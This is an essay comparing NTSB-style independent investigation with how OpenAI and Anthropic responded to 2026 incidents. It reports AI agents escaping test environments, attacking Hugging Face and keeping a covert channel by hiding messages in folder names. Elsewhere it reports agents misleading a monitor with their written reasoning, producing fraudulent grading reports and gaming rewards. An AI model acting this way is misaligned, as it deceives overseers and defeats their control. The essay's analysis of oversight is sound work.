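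Two months before the deadline, Congress moved it to 2018, with extensions available until 2020. In December 2017 an Amtrak train entered a 30 mph zone in Washington state at 80 mph and fell off an overpass, killing three passengers. The NTSB found that train control would have slowed it. The railroads finished the work by the end of 2020, and two weeks later the NTSB closed its remaining recommendations to three railroads (NTSB, 2021). More than 300 people had died in the 154 accidents that the NTSB considered preventable. According to Fortune (2023), the NTSB soon asked for improvements to the finished system.

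The Chatsworth crash probably determined when the law passed, but the NTSB strongly influenced its content. By 2008 the NTSB had a long list of preventable crashes, the House had already approved the text, and some of the technology existed, so legislators who suddenly needed to act had a measure ready. Without the NTSB's decades of advocacy, they might have settled for banning phones in the cab. Even after the law passed, the railroads needed a legal deadline to complete the work.

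The response to the January 2025 collision near Washington has followed a similar course, but much faster. When the NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. Requiring new equipment on aircraft has taken longer. In July, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country had made no progress toward closing many of the safety gaps in the six months since the NTSB issued 50 recommendations. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported in November that House and Senate negotiators had agreed to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. They were still negotiating the military provisions 22 months after the collision.

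### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

AI developers have no public list of recommendations, and nobody outside the companies can mark one as unacceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own remedies for the 2026 break-ins and announced them within a week of each other in late August.

OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access, tightening control over its models' files and using much more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. It also announced stricter alignment requirements, locked away the main model behind the attack and delayed some training runs. Anthropic added a monitor that blocks an agent's escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation and paused higher-risk training for several weeks. It also asked outside testers to follow practices such as checking that a test machine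 is sealed and that the task is possible.

An outsider could check some of these changes much more easily than others.

| Change | Who outside could confirm it was made? | How could they tell whether it works? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation | Evaluators working inside the company | Have a capable model try to escape |
| Live monitoring | Evaluators working inside the company | Stage known misbehaviour and count how much the monitor catches |
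| Practices for outside testers | The testers themselves | Inspect the testers' machines, which Anthropic does not control |
| Stricter alignment requirements | Only someone who can see the criteria and the decisions on each model | Test models before and after, which takes months |
| Pauses in testing and training | Only someone with internal computing records | A pause repairs nothing, so they would have to check what the company did with the time |

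The tests in the first two rows are quite practical. If outsiders staged 50 escapes and the monitor caught all of them, they could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 6% of escapes like those. The tests would need to include agents that explain away their behaviour, since the written reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 misled one of Anthropic's earlier monitors. METR ran a test of this kind when it attacked Anthropic's monitoring in the spring, but the new monitor did not exist yet.

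No outsider appears to have published a test of the August changes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), the METR team at OpenAI, said their inquiry did not cover the company's planned remedies. OpenAI says CrowdStrike and other advisers helped identify changes to its technology and policies, but an adviser who later checked those changes would be assessing their own advice. METR's staff inside Anthropic are well placed to check that company's changes, and the assessors inside OpenAI may be too, if their terms allow it.

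OpenAI had already relied on one repair that failed. When its security team rebuilt the software server in early July, it removed exposed passwords and blocked the route that agents had used to gain control. This closed the holes the team knew about, but the agents were still trying to cheat and looked for others. By 8 July, a day after the hacking tests resumed, they had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board by hiding messages in folder names. An outsider who had first let a model attack the rebuilt server might have discovered the remaining weaknesses before Hugging Face did.

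No later break-in on the scale of the Hugging Face attack is known, but only three months have passed, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident. Smaller warning signs have appeared, such as the fraudulent grading reports and weakened monitoring that OpenAI disclosed in October. These were different failures, and it is slightly reassuring that OpenAI caught them, but monitoring is also one of its main remedies. A Claude model's submission of visa applications to the State Department during a test would be a closer match to the summer's incidents, if the test took place after Anthropic's changes.

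### Independence without power

The train-control case suggests that independent findings change little unless the investigators can enforce them. The rail-wear limit and DC-10 cargo door cases support this view, and there is some evidence from AI too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a METR report published in May 2026 documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. OpenAI had supplied models and information for that report, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months later. Two months may have been too short for the warning to have any effect, but no one at OpenAI was obliged to respond to it.

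The NTSB's record also contains many counterexamples. The board counted 356 "safety actions" in 2025, some of them repairs that organisations made during an investigation. For example, after a light rail vehicle overran its stop near Philadelphia that May, the transit agency worked with the investigators to cut the approach speed at its terminal stations from 15 mph to 5 mph and install a device that triggers the emergency brake. It did this without being ordered to, months before the NTSB's report was due.

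GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001), a study by Congress's audit office, offers a rough measure of how much difference legal power makes. Within six months, the FAA had started about 60% of the rules that Congress ordered, against about a third of those that the NTSB only recommended. But the FAA took at least five years to start a quarter of the ordered rules and a third of the recommended ones, so even legal orders often failed to hurry it. The study covered only 20 orders and 12 recommendations, and it left out recommendations that the FAA never took up, which probably makes the NTSB look more effective than it was. On the other hand, Congress tends to legislate after the worst crashes, when the FAA would have been under pressure to act anyway.

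Investigators don't need the power to enforce their recommendations, as long as someone else has it and is willing to use it. When Gujarat's pollution auditors became more truthful, plants cut their emissions partly because a regulator received the results. The Columbia board could not give NASA orders, but before the next launch a separate panel publicly reported that NASA had not fully met three of the board's 15 conditions for flying again. The rail regulator had the power to set a wear limit but didn't use it. It is hard to name anyone who could make a frontier AI developer in the United States adopt a recommendation.

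### Companies acting on their own findings

Defenders of self-investigation can argue that companies reform faster when the findings are their own. Anthropic had new monitoring and isolation in place about a month after disclosing its incidents, before any outsider had reviewed them, while an NTSB recommendation usually stays open for years.

This comparison is unfair to the NTSB. A company can reconfigure its own servers in an afternoon, but a regulator has to write a rule for a whole industry and invite comments on it. GAO found that the FAA took a median of about two and a half years to finish a major rule after formally starting it. The Philadelphia transit agency moved quickly after talking to outside investigators, and so did Uber after the crash in Tempe. Whether an organisation can make the change itself seems to matter more than who discovered the problem.

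A company may also act on another company's findings. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's original search, and Anthropic says the disclosure also showed that the test environments needed strengthening. If OpenAI had kept its findings private, it might have reformed just as quickly, but Anthropic would not have learned from them.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody can tell in such cases how much of the reform came from the findings and how much from the attention. OpenAI and Anthropic made their August changes during a scandal, when reporters were covering them closely, members of Congress were demanding answers, new legislation looked possible, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's new process for reporting safety issues, for instance, came about two weeks after Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. The railroads were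 under similar pressure in 2008, from deaths, publicity and a pending bill.

Companies' responses to their own findings before outsiders were watching are more informative. Anthropic provides the best example in favour of self-investigation. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training after noticing that a model was learning to game its rewards. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it overhauled them, and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as being broken or easy to cheat on. This was expensive, and no disaster had forced it to. But Anthropic told the public about the overhaul only after the summer's incidents, when it had good reason to want to look careful, and it admits that its reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed tasks.

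Other organisations did much less with what they knew. A track inspector in Montana noted problems with the rail two days before the 2021 derailment but didn't stop to look more closely, probably because he was covering 127 miles of track in a 16-hour day. OpenAI staff saw the message board in May, but the company did not treat the sighting as an emergency until after the attack on Hugging Face.
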